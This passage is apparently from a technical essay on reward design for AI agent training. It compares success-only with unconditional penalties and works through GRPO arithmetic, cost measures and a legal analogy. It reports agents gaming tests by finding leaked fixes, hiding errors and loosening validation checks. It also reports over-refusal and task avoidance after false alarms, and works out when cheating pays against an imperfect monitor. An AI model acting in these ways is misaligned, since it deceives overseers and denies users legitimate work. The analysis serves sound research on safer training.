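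Consider a second shortcut that also raises the chance of success by 5 points, but does no harm in a successful run and 20 units in a failed one. When p is 0.80, it earns 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 on average, against 8.0 for the usual method, so the agent takes it despite the high chance of success. Its expected harm is 0.15 × 20 = 3 units, more than the 2 units from the first shortcut, which the agent refused at this success rate. The unconditional penalty lowers its average to 8.5 − 3 = 5.5, so the agent should refuse this one too.

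A success-only penalty can even discourage precautions. Suppose that making a backup uses computing time that counts as 0.5 units of harm, and leaves the chance of success at 0.80. Expected reward falls from 8.0 to 0.80 × 9.5 = 7.6. The backup prevents damage only in failed runs, where damage doesn't reduce the reward.

Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, trained agents on tasks where checking had a small downside and skipping the check occasionally led to disaster. Their SafeTask benchmark contains 1,295 ordinary requests across 64 business domains. On average, 12.4% of episodes hide a hazard that makes acting without checking likely to cause irreversible damage. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, caused harm in 91.6% of the hazardous episodes before GRPO training and 99.7% after. On a second benchmark, CAPE-Bench, the figure rose from 31.2% to 86.3%. The two other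 models tested also became less safe on both benchmarks.

Dong and colleagues' reward penalized the harm, so a success-only penalty did not cause these results. Acting directly still earned more on average, because checking reduced the reward in every episode and the hazard was rare. A success-only penalty would have made matters worse wherever the disaster also caused the task to fail, because it would have removed the deduction that favoured checking.

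### When every rollout fails

When a penalty applies only on success, the expected penalty for harm is smaller on hard tasks. In training, harm can have no effect on the scores at all. This happens when every rollout in a group fails, because they all score 0 whether or not they caused harm.

The penalty also has no effect in a group with only one success, if the trainer divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 16, that success gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, whether it scored 10 without harm or 8 with harm. With this version of GRPO, a success-only penalty can affect the advantages only if the group has at least two successes with different amounts of harm, assuming that successes still score above zero. The table shows how often groups of 16 fall short of this, if the rollouts are independent.

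| Chance of success | All 16 fail | At most one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 2.8% | 14.1% |
| 0.10 | 18.5% | 51.5% |
| 0.05 | 44.0% | 81.1% |
| 0.02 | 72.4% | 96.0% |

The agent starts learning how to succeed before it starts learning to avoid harm. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, the strength of a group's training signal is √(k(G − k))/G, where k is the number of successes in a group of G attempts. With one success in eight, that is 0.33, two-thirds of the maximum of 0.5, but the same group provides no signal about harm. On the hardest tasks, training therefore reinforces the first methods that work, harmful or not, before it teaches restraint. Restraint learned on easier tasks may carry over, but the rewards on the hard tasks don't teach it.

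Groups with no successes are common on hard tasks. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) reports that ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of a set of hard maths problems when given 16 tries at each. Beliaev's remedy is to start the model partway through a correct solution and adjust how much of it is given so that about half the attempts succeed. With a success-only penalty, this would also raise the expected penalty for harm to about half of λ. The method eventually withdraws this help, and the expected penalty would then fall again.

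*RLVP* shows that an agent can learn to avoid harm while it still fails at most tasks. The paper compares a 4-billion-parameter model trained with and without penalties for destructive commands on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. The model succeeded 9.7% of the time with the penalties and 12.2% without them, a difference within the variation between runs. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 per episode without the penalties to 0.66 with them. Productive actions rose from about 4 per episode to about 13, so the agent didn't avoid harm simply by doing less.

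*RLVP* compared its method with a reward for success alone, not with a success-only penalty. But at a success rate of 12%, a success-only penalty would not have applied in about 88% of episodes, so it would probably have had much the same effect as no penalty. The general method in *RLVP* also rewards good actions, which may explain some of the improvement.

In another test, an 8-billion-parameter model tried to repair real software and fixed essentially no bugs. Training on success alone left its behaviour unchanged. When training also scored its conduct, the model ran more tests, repeated fewer errors and made fewer untested edits, though it still fixed no bugs. But penalties can also train an agent not to act, as they did in SafeLife. In a theorem-proving experiment, penalising faulty steps without rewarding success reduced the success rate to almost zero in all three runs.

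### What the arithmetic assumes

The shortcut example assumes that the agent can estimate p, or at least that it can behave differently on easy and hard tasks. Suppose half its tasks have a success rate of 0.80 and half 0.10, and it can't tell them apart. Its average success rate is 0.45. Refusing the shortcut everywhere earns 4.5 and taking it everywhere earns 0.50 × 8 = 4.0, so the agent should refuse it even on the hard tasks.

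Current agents estimate their chances of success badly and are usually too optimistic. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict whether coding agents built on the same model would succeed. After reviewing the finished patches, Gemini 3 Pro estimated a 77% chance of success on average, but the true rate was 22%. *Blind Spots* (2026) found overconfidence of 13 to 41 percentage points on terminal tasks in every model tested. If an agent chose its methods by explicitly calculating expected reward, optimism would make it more careful under a success-only penalty. An agent with a true p of 0.10 that believed it was 0.50 would compare 5.0 with 4.4 and refuse the shortcut.

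That accidental protection may not last through a run. Kaddour and colleagues also asked models to estimate their chance of success while they worked. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through, while its true success rate was 27%. The estimates fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs. With a p of 0.27, the shortcut in the example has an expected value of 2.56, compared with 2.7 without it. With a p of 0.17, the shortcut has the higher expected value, 1.76 compared with 1.7. An agent whose estimate fell without good reason could therefore start causing harm late in a run that was going to succeed.

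Better estimates of the chance of success could also make the problem worse. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training that taught an agent to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail, though not which attempts at the same task would fail. That is enough for the agent to save its shortcuts for hard tasks. Training can produce this pattern even without an explicit estimate, if hard tasks have recognizable features and shortcuts on those tasks earn more reward.

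Another assumption is that the reward measures harm correctly. If a monitor detects only half the harm, the expected penalty per unit of harm under a success-only penalty falls from λp to λp/2. In the example, the unconditional penalty still outweighs the 0.5 points gained from the shortcut as long as the monitor detects more than a quarter of the harm. The success-only penalty requires at least 29% detection when p is 0.80, and perfect detection when p is 0.20. False alarms cause the opposite problem. In an airline customer-service test, *RLVP* applied general rules about the order of actions that had little to do with whether the agent was following the airline's policy. The agent soon learned to avoid the risky calls altogether and stopped doing its job.

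Finally, the arithmetic assumes that training strengthens whatever earns the highest average reward. GRPO only approximates this, because it rescales rewards separately within each group. If 15 of 16 rollouts score 10 and one causes a disaster, the disaster gets an advantage of −3.87 whether it scored −10 or −80. In a group with no disaster, where half the rollouts lose 0.5 points by checking first, the careful rollouts get −1 and the careless ones get +1. They would get the same advantages if checking lost them only 0.05 points. GRPO can therefore strongly discourage a precaution that barely lowers the reward, and it doesn't penalize a rare disaster in proportion to the reward lost.

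Dong and colleagues use this to explain why larger penalties did so little in their experiments. When they multiplied every negative reward by 8, Qwen3-8B still caused harm in 94.3% of SafeTask's hazardous episodes. Their method, which gives much more weight to the lowest-scoring rollouts in each group, reduced this to 66.5%. But it gives harmful rollouts that extra weight only if they score lowest. Under a success-only penalty, a disastrous failure and a harmless one both score 0, so the method would give them the same weight.

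## What failed runs cost when nothing is charged for them

A costly failure is a failed run in which the agent did harm or used resources but lost no reward for it. The developer still pays for the computing time during training, and after release a user may pay for the tokens and have to deal with any damage.

There is fairly good evidence that failed runs use more tokens and tool calls than successful ones. There is much less evidence that the reward causes this extra usage, and therefore that penalizing the agent for usage in failed runs would reduce it. Some of the extra usage would occur under any reward.

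### When carrying on is free

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for success and loses 0.01 points per tool call. It has made 20 calls and is stuck. Another 30 calls would give it a 2% chance of success.

Under an unconditional penalty, continuing earns 0.02 points on average but adds 0.30 to the penalty, so the agent should stop. Under a success-only penalty, stopping scores 0 and continuing scores an average of 0.02 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.01, so the agent should continue. The expected penalty for the extra calls is low because the run will probably fail. With these numbers, any chance of success is worth pursuing until the total reaches 100 calls, when even a success would score 0.

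A reward for success alone would create the same incentive, since carrying on would then be worth 0.02. So a success-only penalty doesn't make failure any worse for the agent than having no penalty would.

### How GRPO treats long wrong answers

The training algorithm can also lengthen failed runs, even if the reward ignores length completely. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced one such effect to a division in GRPO's formula. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, then averages over the tokens in that answer. Each token's weight in the update is therefore

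weight per token = advantage ÷ number of tokens in the answer

Take a group of four answers, two right and two wrong, with one short and one long answer of each kind.

| Answer | Advantage | Tokens | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | +1 | 200 | +0.005 |
| Long, correct | +1 | 2,000 | +0.0005 |
| Short, wrong | −1 | 200 | −0.005 |
| Long, wrong | −1 | 2,000 | −0.0005 |

Suppose the two wrong answers begin identically. At some point the short one states its wrong result, while the long one keeps reasoning and reaches a wrong result later. Training lowers the probability of stopping there ten times as strongly as the probability of continuing. Over many updates, this should make wrong answers longer. The same division favours short answers among the correct ones.

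A success-only length penalty can't correct this, because both wrong answers score 0 whatever their length. An unconditional penalty helps but might have to be very large. If the other three rewards in the table stayed the same, the long wrong answer would have to score about −1.4 before its tokens received as strong a push as those of the short one, which means a penalty larger than the full reward for a correct answer.

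Liu and colleagues removed the cause instead. Their version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant rather than by the answer's length, and doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. They compared it with ordinary GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on competition maths with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began rising more slowly, but Dr. GRPO largely prevented this. On five test sets, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO.

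That experiment changed both the length division and the division by standard deviation, so it doesn't measure the effect of either alone. But the division by standard deviation mainly changes how much each question counts, so the length division is the more natural explanation for a change in length. Liu and colleagues also found the length division outside GRPO, in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older training algorithm whose published formula doesn't contain it.

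### How large the effect is

Later work disagrees about the size of this bias. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) compares GRPO with two simpler methods by training a model of the same size on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Both simpler methods sample answers, check them, and adjust the model directly. One makes correct answers more likely and wrong answers less likely, while the other learns from correct answers only.

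Under GRPO and the method that used both kinds of answer, wrong answers first got shorter and then much longer. Under the method that used only correct answers, right and wrong answers stayed about the same length. This fits the idea that long wrong answers come from the way training handles failures. However, leaving out wrong answers is a bigger change than removing the division. The groups of wrong answers also weren't comparable, because GRPO solved 71% of the test puzzles and the correct-only method 54%. GRPO's remaining failures were probably on harder puzzles, which may need longer answers under any method.

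*R²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller change in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school maths. Wrong answers averaged 281 tokens after 100 steps of GRPO and 295 late in training, an increase of 5%. Correct answers stayed at 212. These averages cover only the first 100 test questions. The late model got about 81% of the full test set right, so the 295 figure is probably an average of around 20 wrong answers, and a few long ones could account for the whole increase.

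Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, describe the length bias in GRPO as "not very significant", because correct and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update, so the push towards short correct answers roughly offsets the push towards long wrong ones. They don't measure this offset separately. Even if it keeps the average length stable, the gap in length between correct and wrong answers could still be widening.

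The same paper describes a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits updates one whole answer at a time. GSPO discards more wrong answers than correct ones, so the preference for short correct answers dominates. When the team trained the same image-and-text model with both algorithms, its answers got longer under GRPO and shrank sharply under GSPO. Adding a set of harder maths problems to the training questions made answers grow even under GSPO. A developer therefore can't predict from the reward formula alone whether failed runs will get longer.

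### Wrong answers under a penalty on correct ones

None of these experiments used a success-only length penalty. To show that such a penalty makes failures longer, an experiment would have to compare the length of wrong answers under it with their length under an unconditional penalty.

In *Not All Tokens Matter*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) come fairly close to measuring how a correct-only length reward affects wrong answers. They rebuilt several length rewards in the same PPO setup, including Arora and Zanette's correct-only reward. On MATH-500, that reward cut the average answer to 2,395 tokens, from 2,771 without a length reward, and accuracy rose from 81.4% to 82.6%. But the averages for these rebuilt rewards combine right and wrong answers. The paper separates them only for ordinary PPO and for its own method, BINGO, which acts directly on wrong answers. BINGO rewards longer useful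 reasoning in wrong answers early in training and penalizes it later. Wrong answers grew and then shrank, as this schedule would suggest, and ended up much shorter than under ordinary PPO. So a trainer can shorten failures by scoring their length, but it's still unclear what happens to them when only the length of successes is scored.

The run by Lee and colleagues that collapsed with no length term on wrong answers ended at 59.6% accuracy and an average of 591 tokens per answer. Even if its correct answers had used no tokens, the 40.4% that were wrong could have averaged at most 591 ÷ 0.404, or about 1,460 tokens. Before training, the average for all answers was 5,553. Wrong answers must therefore have become much shorter, although the reward never penalized their length.

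A length penalty that applies only to successful runs may also shorten failed ones, because a model writes most of an answer before it is settled whether the answer will be right. If training teaches the model to skip checks or stop early on problems it usually solves, it may do the same on problems it gets wrong. The penalty leaves length unaffected only where the model can tell that it is failing, or where the length comes from something that happens only in failed runs, such as retrying a broken command.

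A proper test would train the same model with no length penalty, with a success-only penalty and with an unconditional penalty. It would use several random seeds for each and a trainer without the length division, then compare the lengths of wrong answers on problems that all three versions sometimes fail. None of the experiments above does this, so the claim that success-only penalties make failures longer remains a prediction.

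### What failed agent runs cost

Most of the evidence that failed runs are expensive comes from agents that were already trained and whose training rewards are largely unknown. The broadest study, *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), introduces TAE-Bench, a benchmark of 191 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code. Of these, 148 are routine tasks, such as applying a reimbursement policy to receipts, and 43 are strategy tasks, in which the agent must work out a hidden structure or choose between explanations. Twenty-seven models attempted every task with the same tools and agent software, for a total of 5,157 runs.

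For all 27 models, failed runs averaged more tool calls and more rounds (model turns) than successful ones. The median model used 2.08 times as many rounds when it failed. Failed runs also accounted for a larger share of each model's tokens than of its tasks.

Token use grows faster than the number of rounds because an agent normally sends the whole conversation back to the model on every turn. In the benchmark's fit for the median model, tokens grow as rounds to the power 1.67, so a run with 2.08 times the rounds would use about 3.4 times the tokens.

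*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, gives more mixed results. Every agent had the same job on a private code repository: find an issue, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. The researchers checked the repository afterwards instead of trusting the agent's report. They used five models and seven scaffoldings, the programs that pass messages to the model and carry out its commands. Some agents reached the repository through ordinary command-line programs, and others through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of describing outside tools to a model.

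Of 46 runs, 40 completed the job. The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, more than twice the 81,510 used by the median completed run. The paper also gives slightly different medians, 170,937 and 83,600, which still differ by more than a factor of two.

However, eight of the completed runs used two very economical scaffoldings that needed only about 15,000 tokens and never failed. All six failures happened on the other five scaffoldings. The comparison is therefore partly between heavy and light software. On those five scaffoldings, the results look quite different:

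| Runs on the five heavier scaffoldings | Failed runs | Share of tokens used by failed runs | Average tokens, failed | Average tokens, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 3 of 19 | 7.3% | 78,000 | about 186,000 |
| MCP | 3 of 19 | 9.8% | 181,000 | about 312,000 |

The averages come from dividing the reported totals by the number of runs. Failures made up 16% of the runs in each row but used less than 10% of the tokens, so the average failed run used fewer tokens than the average completed one. In the MCP row, the difference is largely due to one run in which a small model made 108 tool calls and used 2.4 million tokens before completing the job. Without that run, failed and completed MCP runs used about the same number of tokens on average. The command-line failures used few tokens partly because two of them came from the same small model, which gave up partway or skipped the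 final report in the runs it failed.

Failed runs accounted for 12.9% of the money spent on MCP runs, compared with 2.2% for the command line, though six failures are too few to support firm conclusions. The MCP share first appeared to be more than 40%, but it fell after Alier Forment and colleagues corrected a password setting they had entered incorrectly in one configuration and repeated those runs.

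The TAE-Bench results are harder to dismiss because the pattern appears in every model. But some models still make few tool calls when they fail. MiMo-V2.6-Flash failed 35 of the 43 strategy tasks, more than most of the others, yet it averaged 49 tool calls on them, the fewest of any open-weight model tested. Xiaomi trained it with a success-only length penalty. If that kind of penalty generally made failures long, this model's average should have been among the highest. It is only one model, though, and it may give up early.

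### Hard tasks and time limits

Failed runs could use more tokens simply because agents fail more often on hard tasks, which take more work whether or not the agent succeeds. For example, Kimi-K3, another model in TAE-Bench, averaged 16.5 million tokens on strategy tasks and failed 28 of 43, while it averaged 1.55 million on routine tasks and failed 32 of 148.

If its failed runs had used as many tokens as its successful runs on the same type of task, they would still have used 28 × 16.5 + 32 × 1.55 = 512 million of its 939 million tokens, or 54% of the tokens for 31% of the tasks. Tasks also differ in difficulty within each type, so difficulty could account for more than this.

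Failed runs also tend to be longer because a run usually stops when it succeeds, while a run that hasn't succeeded may continue until it reaches a limit. If an agent has a 5% chance of finishing on each call and a limit of 50 calls, successful runs average about 16 calls and every failed run takes 50. About 8% of runs fail, and they use 21% of all the calls. A failed run uses about three times as many calls as a successful one, even though every task in this example is equally hard and the reward plays no part.

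Comparing runs on the same task removes differences in difficulty. In TAE-Bench, some models succeeded and others failed on 166 of the 191 tasks. On one of these, an image-based geometry puzzle, Kimi-K3 failed after 64 calls and its successor, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, succeeded after 35. The older model submitted an answer that conflicted with evidence it had already gathered, while the newer one compared whole candidate shapes with the image. But the two models differed in skill as well as outcome. The benchmark's systematic same-task comparisons include only tasks that both models solved, so they don't cover failures.

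A better comparison would be between failed and successful attempts by the same model at the same task, but TAE-Bench keeps only one run for each model and task. Developers who train with GRPO already have the data in their groups of rollouts. For each group that contains both failures and successes, they could report the lengths of each. Stopping on success would still tend to make successful attempts shorter, so developers would also need to know how many failures ran into the limit.

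Even a perfect comparison of this kind would show only that failed runs use a lot of resources. To find out whether the reward causes this, a developer has to train with two different rewards and compare the failed runs.

### Scores that leave out failed runs

Some common measures of efficiency give no information about the cost of failure. A good example is Success weighted by Path Length, or SPL, which Anderson and colleagues proposed in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) for robots and simulated agents that must find their way to a goal. For each attempt, let S be 1 for success and 0 for failure, ℓ the length of the shortest route, and d the distance the agent actually travelled. Then

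SPL = average over all attempts of S × ℓ ÷ max(ℓ, d)

An agent that takes the shortest route scores 1 for that attempt, and one that succeeds after travelling twice as far scores 0.5. A failure scores 0, however far the agent travelled.

Suppose two robots each make four attempts at goals 10 metres away. Both succeed twice, once in 10 metres and once in 20. On each failure, the first robot gives up after 5 metres and the second wanders for 500. Both have an SPL of (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.375. The first robot travelled 40 metres in total and the second travelled 1,030.

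Success weighted by Completion Time, which Yokoyama, Ha and Batra introduced in 2021, replaces the two distances with times. The shortest route isn't always the fastest for a robot that has to slow down to turn, so time can be a fairer measure of a good run. But a failure still scores 0 whether it lasted ten seconds or an hour. If a developer used either score as a training reward, it would discourage slow successes but not slow failures. Every success would still score higher than any failure, because its score would be above zero.

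TAE-Bench's effective interaction rate has the same gap. It is the share of tool calls that found new evidence for the task or prepared for a call that did, averaged over successful runs only. On strategy tasks, Kimi-K3 scores 39.6% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro scores 33.9%, so the older model looks more efficient. But Kimi-K3 solved 15 of the 43 tasks to Kimi-K3.1-Pro's 28, and used 3.4 times as many tokens per run. *Beyond Task Success* reports accuracy, calls and tokens alongside the rate, and includes failed runs in its averages for calls and tokens, so the comparison is misleading only if someone quotes the rate alone.

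Average costs have the same weakness if they cover only completed runs. Alier Forment and colleagues chose to report costs this way because a failed run delivers nothing, so its cost per completed job has no meaning. That is reasonable for someone asking what a successful run uses. Someone who needs the job done, and will retry until it is, has to pay for the failures too. If p is the chance of success on each attempt,

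cost per success = average cost of a success + ((1 − p) ÷ p) × average cost of a failure

The table shows the result if a successful run uses 100,000 tokens and a failed one uses 200,000.

| Chance of success | Average over completed runs | Average over all runs | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100,000 | 110,000 | 122,000 |
| 0.50 | 100,000 | 150,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.20 | 100,000 | 180,000 | 900,000 |
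| 0.10 | 100,000 | 190,000 | 1,900,000 |

Including failed runs in average token use helps little, because the average still divides by the number of attempts rather than solved tasks. On strategy tasks, one of the two Kimi models uses 3.4 times as many tokens per run as the other, but 6.4 times as many per solved task (about 47 million against 7.4 million).

Whether failed runs are counted matters much less when most runs succeed. In the repository study, counting them raises the tokens used per completed job on the five heavier scaffoldings from about 186,000 to 201,000 with the command line, and from 312,000 to 346,000 with MCP. But a configuration that never succeeds has no average over completed runs. For example, qwen-code running GLM-5.2 with MCP failed all four of its attempts across the main study and its repetitions, using tokens each time. Alier Forment and colleagues mark such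 cases as undefined and report spending on failed runs in a separate table.

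## Cancelling the reward of a run that broke the rules

Some developers cancel the reward when a monitor detects a violation, so a success scores 0. This is the strictest penalty a success-only scheme can impose without scoring a completed run below a failed one. But honest failures also score 0, so an agent has very little to lose by cheating on a task it nearly always fails.

### When cheating pays

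Suppose an agent has to repair a program and earns 1 point if the program's tests pass. It can work on the fault, which succeeds with probability q, or look for a leaked copy of the answer, which gets it through the tests with probability c. A monitor detects cheating with probability d. Under a cancelled reward, honest work earns q on average and cheating earns c(1 − d), so cheating pays when

c(1 − d) > q.

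If q is 0.02, c is 0.6 and d is 0.9, cheating earns 0.06, three times the 0.02 that honest work earns, even though the monitor catches nine cheats in ten. Out of 100 attempts to cheat, 40 fail, 54 pass the tests but lose the reward, and 6 keep it.

Now suppose the developer also deducts k points for every detected attempt, whether or not the tests pass. Cheating then earns c(1 − d) − dk, and it stops paying when

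k > (c(1 − d) − q) ÷ d = (0.06 − 0.02) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.044.

The developer could improve the monitor instead, but it would have to detect more than 1 − q/c (96.7%) of the cheating. The table compares the two remedies at different levels of difficulty, with c still at 0.6.

| Honest success rate (q) | Detection needed if the reward is only cancelled | Extra charge needed at 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
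| 0.50 | 16.7% | none |
| 0.10 | 83.3% | none |
| 0.02 | 96.7% | 0.044 |
| 0.002 | 99.7% | 0.064 |

Cancelling the reward is enough on tasks that the agent can do honestly at least 6% of the time. As tasks get harder, the detection rate needed approaches 100%, but the charge needed never exceeds 0.067. A charge of 0.07 would therefore remove the gain from cheating at any difficulty, provided c and d stayed the same.

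Part of this improvement comes from letting scores go below zero, and part from penalizing failed attempts. If the developer deducted k only from detected cheats that had passed the tests, k would have to exceed 0.044 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.074. That isn't much higher, because most of these cheats pass. If only one cheat in twenty passed, a penalty on successes alone would have to be twenty times as large as one on every detected attempt.

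The same problem occurs in a GRPO group. Suppose one of 16 rollouts cheats undetected and passes, five are detected cheats, and ten are honest failures. If detection only cancels the reward, the undetected cheat gets an advantage of +3.87 and the other fifteen rollouts each get −0.26. If each detected cheat is also charged 0.05, the detected cheats get −0.39 and the honest failures −0.19. The undetected cheat still gets +3.86, so the charge has to discourage cheating through the many cheats that the monitor catches.

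### Resets and multiplied scores in MiMo-V2.6

When Xiaomi trained the MiMo-V2.6 models, it cancelled the reward for runs in which the agent cheated. When agents cheated on tasks that involved repairing real software, they usually did it by finding the published fix. One agent had to fix a bug in pytest, a Python testing tool. It installed a later release and read the repaired code.

On most coding tasks, a grading agent examined every run in any group that contained both passes and failures. If it confirmed that a run had relied on a leaked or outside answer, the training system reset that run's reward to zero and treated it as a failure before computing the advantages. If all the passes in a group came from cheating, every reward in the group becomes zero, and the group provides no signal against cheating. This is most likely on the hardest tasks, where honest passes are rare.

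Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout training for both models, so the incentive in the inequality didn't lead to widespread detected cheating. But the reset was only one of several defences. Xiaomi removed later versions of the code and other traces of the answers from the training environments, and restricted network access. It also had a "hack agent" search for exploits, and repeated the clean-up until that agent could find none. These measures reduce c, the chance that cheating works. With q at 0.02 and d at 0.9, cheating has a lower expected reward than honest work once c falls below 0.2, even without an extra penalty. It's unclear how much the reset contributed, because Xiaomi trained a model without the grading agent but doesn't report how often it cheated, and the 2% figure leaves out cheating that the checks missed.

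For a subset of coding tasks with high pass rates, Xiaomi used a milder rule:

reward = test result × solution score × behaviour score

The test result is 1 or 0. The other two scores rate the quality of the code and how the agent worked, including whether it gathered evidence and checked its changes. A passing run with scores of 0.8 and 0.5 earns their product, 0.4. A failed run earns 0 however carelessly the agent worked, just as Xiaomi's length penalty doesn't apply to failed runs. Using this rule only on tasks with high pass rates limits the problem, because most runs pass and the expected penalty for bad behaviour is therefore close to the full penalty.

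Scoring only the successes can still improve how an agent works. On the other coding tasks, the grader also ranked the passing runs by quality and shifted credit towards the better ones. Xiaomi trained the smaller model on coding tasks alone, both with and without this grading. The version trained without it increasingly hid errors, loosened validation checks and changed evaluation-specific settings to pass tests, while the version trained with it tended to write smaller patches that stayed within the request.

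Xiaomi's separate penalties for faulty tool calls also apply in failed runs. If a failed run has an advantage of −0.5 and the multiplier for faulty tokens is 2, the tokens in a malformed call get −1.0. The system reduces the penalty on the run's other tokens, within set limits, to keep the total the same. Another rule can stop a run as soon as a fault appears, set its outcome reward to zero, and treat the faulty turn differently from the earlier ones. The system can therefore cancel a run's reward and also penalize the action that caused the cancellation.

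### A deduction whatever the outcome

*ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) describes an agent for financial advisers that is penalized for breaking rules whether or not it succeeds at its task. The agent looks up clients' holdings and market data, and it must not promise returns or recommend individual stocks. Its reward adds up to 1 point each for correct formatting, correct tool use and efficiency, then deducts 10 points if the run breaks a compliance rule. A run that earns all 3 points but breaks a rule therefore scores −7, which is lower than the 0 for a run that fails on everything but breaks no rule.

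Liu found that a deduction of 5 was too weak and that a deduction of 20 worked no better than one of 10. With a deduction of 5, a perfect run that broke a rule would already score −2, below every compliant run, so the ranking alone doesn't explain why 5 was too weak. One possible reason is that violations the checker missed kept their full reward.

The checker first searched for forbidden phrases and then used a small trained classifier. The checker missed an answer that said a client who had withdrawn $500,000 might be losing confidence in the market and recommended that the adviser monitor her emotional state. Even a large deduction has little effect on violations like this, because the expected deduction is dk and d, the chance of detection, is close to zero.

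The results suggest that the 10-point deduction accounted for only a small part of the drop in violations. In tests on 500 real queries, a model trained on success or failure alone broke compliance rules 6.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for a model trained on the four-part reward but with the components of its tool-use score added instead of multiplied. The full system broke them only 0.8% of the time, but it had an extra stage of training on 2,038 pairs of answers that compliance officers had ranked. Liu says that removing the deduction increased violations but gives no figure, so the comparison between 6.5% and 6.2% is the best available evidence of its effect. The extra stage at first made the agent refuse too often, in 8% of cases. Liu reduced this to 1.5%, partly by adding about 300 pairs in which a helpful answer ranked above an overcautious one.

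### Completion under Policy

An evaluation score, like a training reward, can fail to penalize rule-breaking in runs that fail anyway. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) tested three web agents on 375 office tasks with 3,057 rules attached. One rule might require the agent to ask before deleting a customer record, and another might forbid it to invent missing data. The main score, Completion under Policy (CuP), gives a task 1 point if the agent completes it without breaking any rule and 0 otherwise. Used as a training reward, CuP would cancel the reward for completing a task whenever the agent broke a rule.

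The agents completed 24.3% of tasks on average but scored 15.0% on CuP, so about 38% of their completed tasks involved a violation, which the completion rate alone would not show.

Like any cancelled reward, CuP gives a harmless failure the same score as one in which the agent deleted the wrong record, and a minor violation the same score as a serious one. If a developer trained an agent on CuP, the agent would have no reason to avoid breaking more rules once it had broken one.

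The gap between an agent's completion rate and its CuP score can mislead. WebVoyager completed 12.8% of tasks and scored 10.3% on CuP, so about 80% of its completed tasks were free of violations. Another agent, WorkArena-Legacy, completed 26% and scored 15%, so its share was about 58%. WebVoyager looks safer by this comparison, but Levy and colleagues attribute its narrow gap to how seldom it got far enough for the rules to apply. They therefore also report the Risk Ratio, which counts violations of one kind of rule across all tasks, completed or not, and divides by the number of rules of that kind. WebVoyager's Risk Ratio was 0.176 for rules on asking for consent and 0.221 for rules on sticking to instructions.

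The headline scores also count a task as a success if any of three attempts succeeds, even if the other two fail or break the rules. When Levy and colleagues required all three attempts to succeed without a violation, the agents scored between 2% and 5%.

### Why the law punishes failed attempts

Criminal law faces a similar choice about whether to punish failed attempts, since a failed robbery may do no harm. *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts* (Shavell, 1990) argues that punishing attempts deters crime by making punishment more likely. People decide against a crime if the expected punishment outweighs what they hope to gain. The state could also raise the expected punishment by catching more of the people who succeed, but that would cost more.

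For example, suppose a theft is worth $1,000 to the thief and succeeds half the time, so an attempt is worth $500 on average. The police catch one thief in five, and the fine is $4,000. If the law fines only successful thieves, the expected fine is 0.5 × 0.2 × $4,000 = $400, so the attempt is worthwhile. If it also fines those who fail, the expected fine is $800, and the thief loses money on average. To reach $800 by fining only successful thieves $4,000, the police would have to catch 40% of them.

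The argument about the effort of checking applies well to training. Xiaomi's grader already reads the failed runs in groups where some runs succeed and others fail, so penalizing any cheating it finds there would take little extra checking. It would have to read more runs to cover groups in which every run fails.

Shavell argues that a court with full information about an act can punish an attempt as severely as causing the harm, but a court that knows less should also consider how likely the attempt was to succeed. Earlier, in *Criminal Law and the Optimal use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (1985), Shavell noted that even if deterrence justifies punishing attempts, this doesn't show any advantage in punishing them less severely than harmful acts, as criminal law does. Shavell's 1990 article does call for a lesser punishment when an attempt was less harmful or dangerous than the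 completed act. But if the same attempt to copy an answer passes the tests in one rollout and fails in another only by luck, it was equally dangerous both times, so that reasoning wouldn't justify a smaller penalty for the failure.

In reinforcement learning, a penalty on a failed attempt affects training whether or not the agent expected to fail. An old objection to punishing attempted crimes therefore doesn't apply, even if it holds for people. The objection is that such punishment can't deter anyone, because people who set out to commit a crime expect to succeed. The legal text *§ 27.04 Punishing Attempts* credits the philosopher H.L.A. Hart with showing that this is a fallacy.

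### Leniency for turning back

A charge on every attempt can remove the reason to stop partway. Suppose the agent in the first example has started looking for a leaked answer, and the monitor will detect this 90% of the time whatever the agent does next. If the agent carries on, it earns 0.06 − 0.9k on average, where k is the charge. If it returns to honest work but detection still brings the charge and cancels the reward, it earns only 0.002 − 0.9k, so carrying on is better however large k is. If the developer waives both penalties for agents that turn back, honest work earns 0.02 again, and turning back is better once k exceeds about 0.044.

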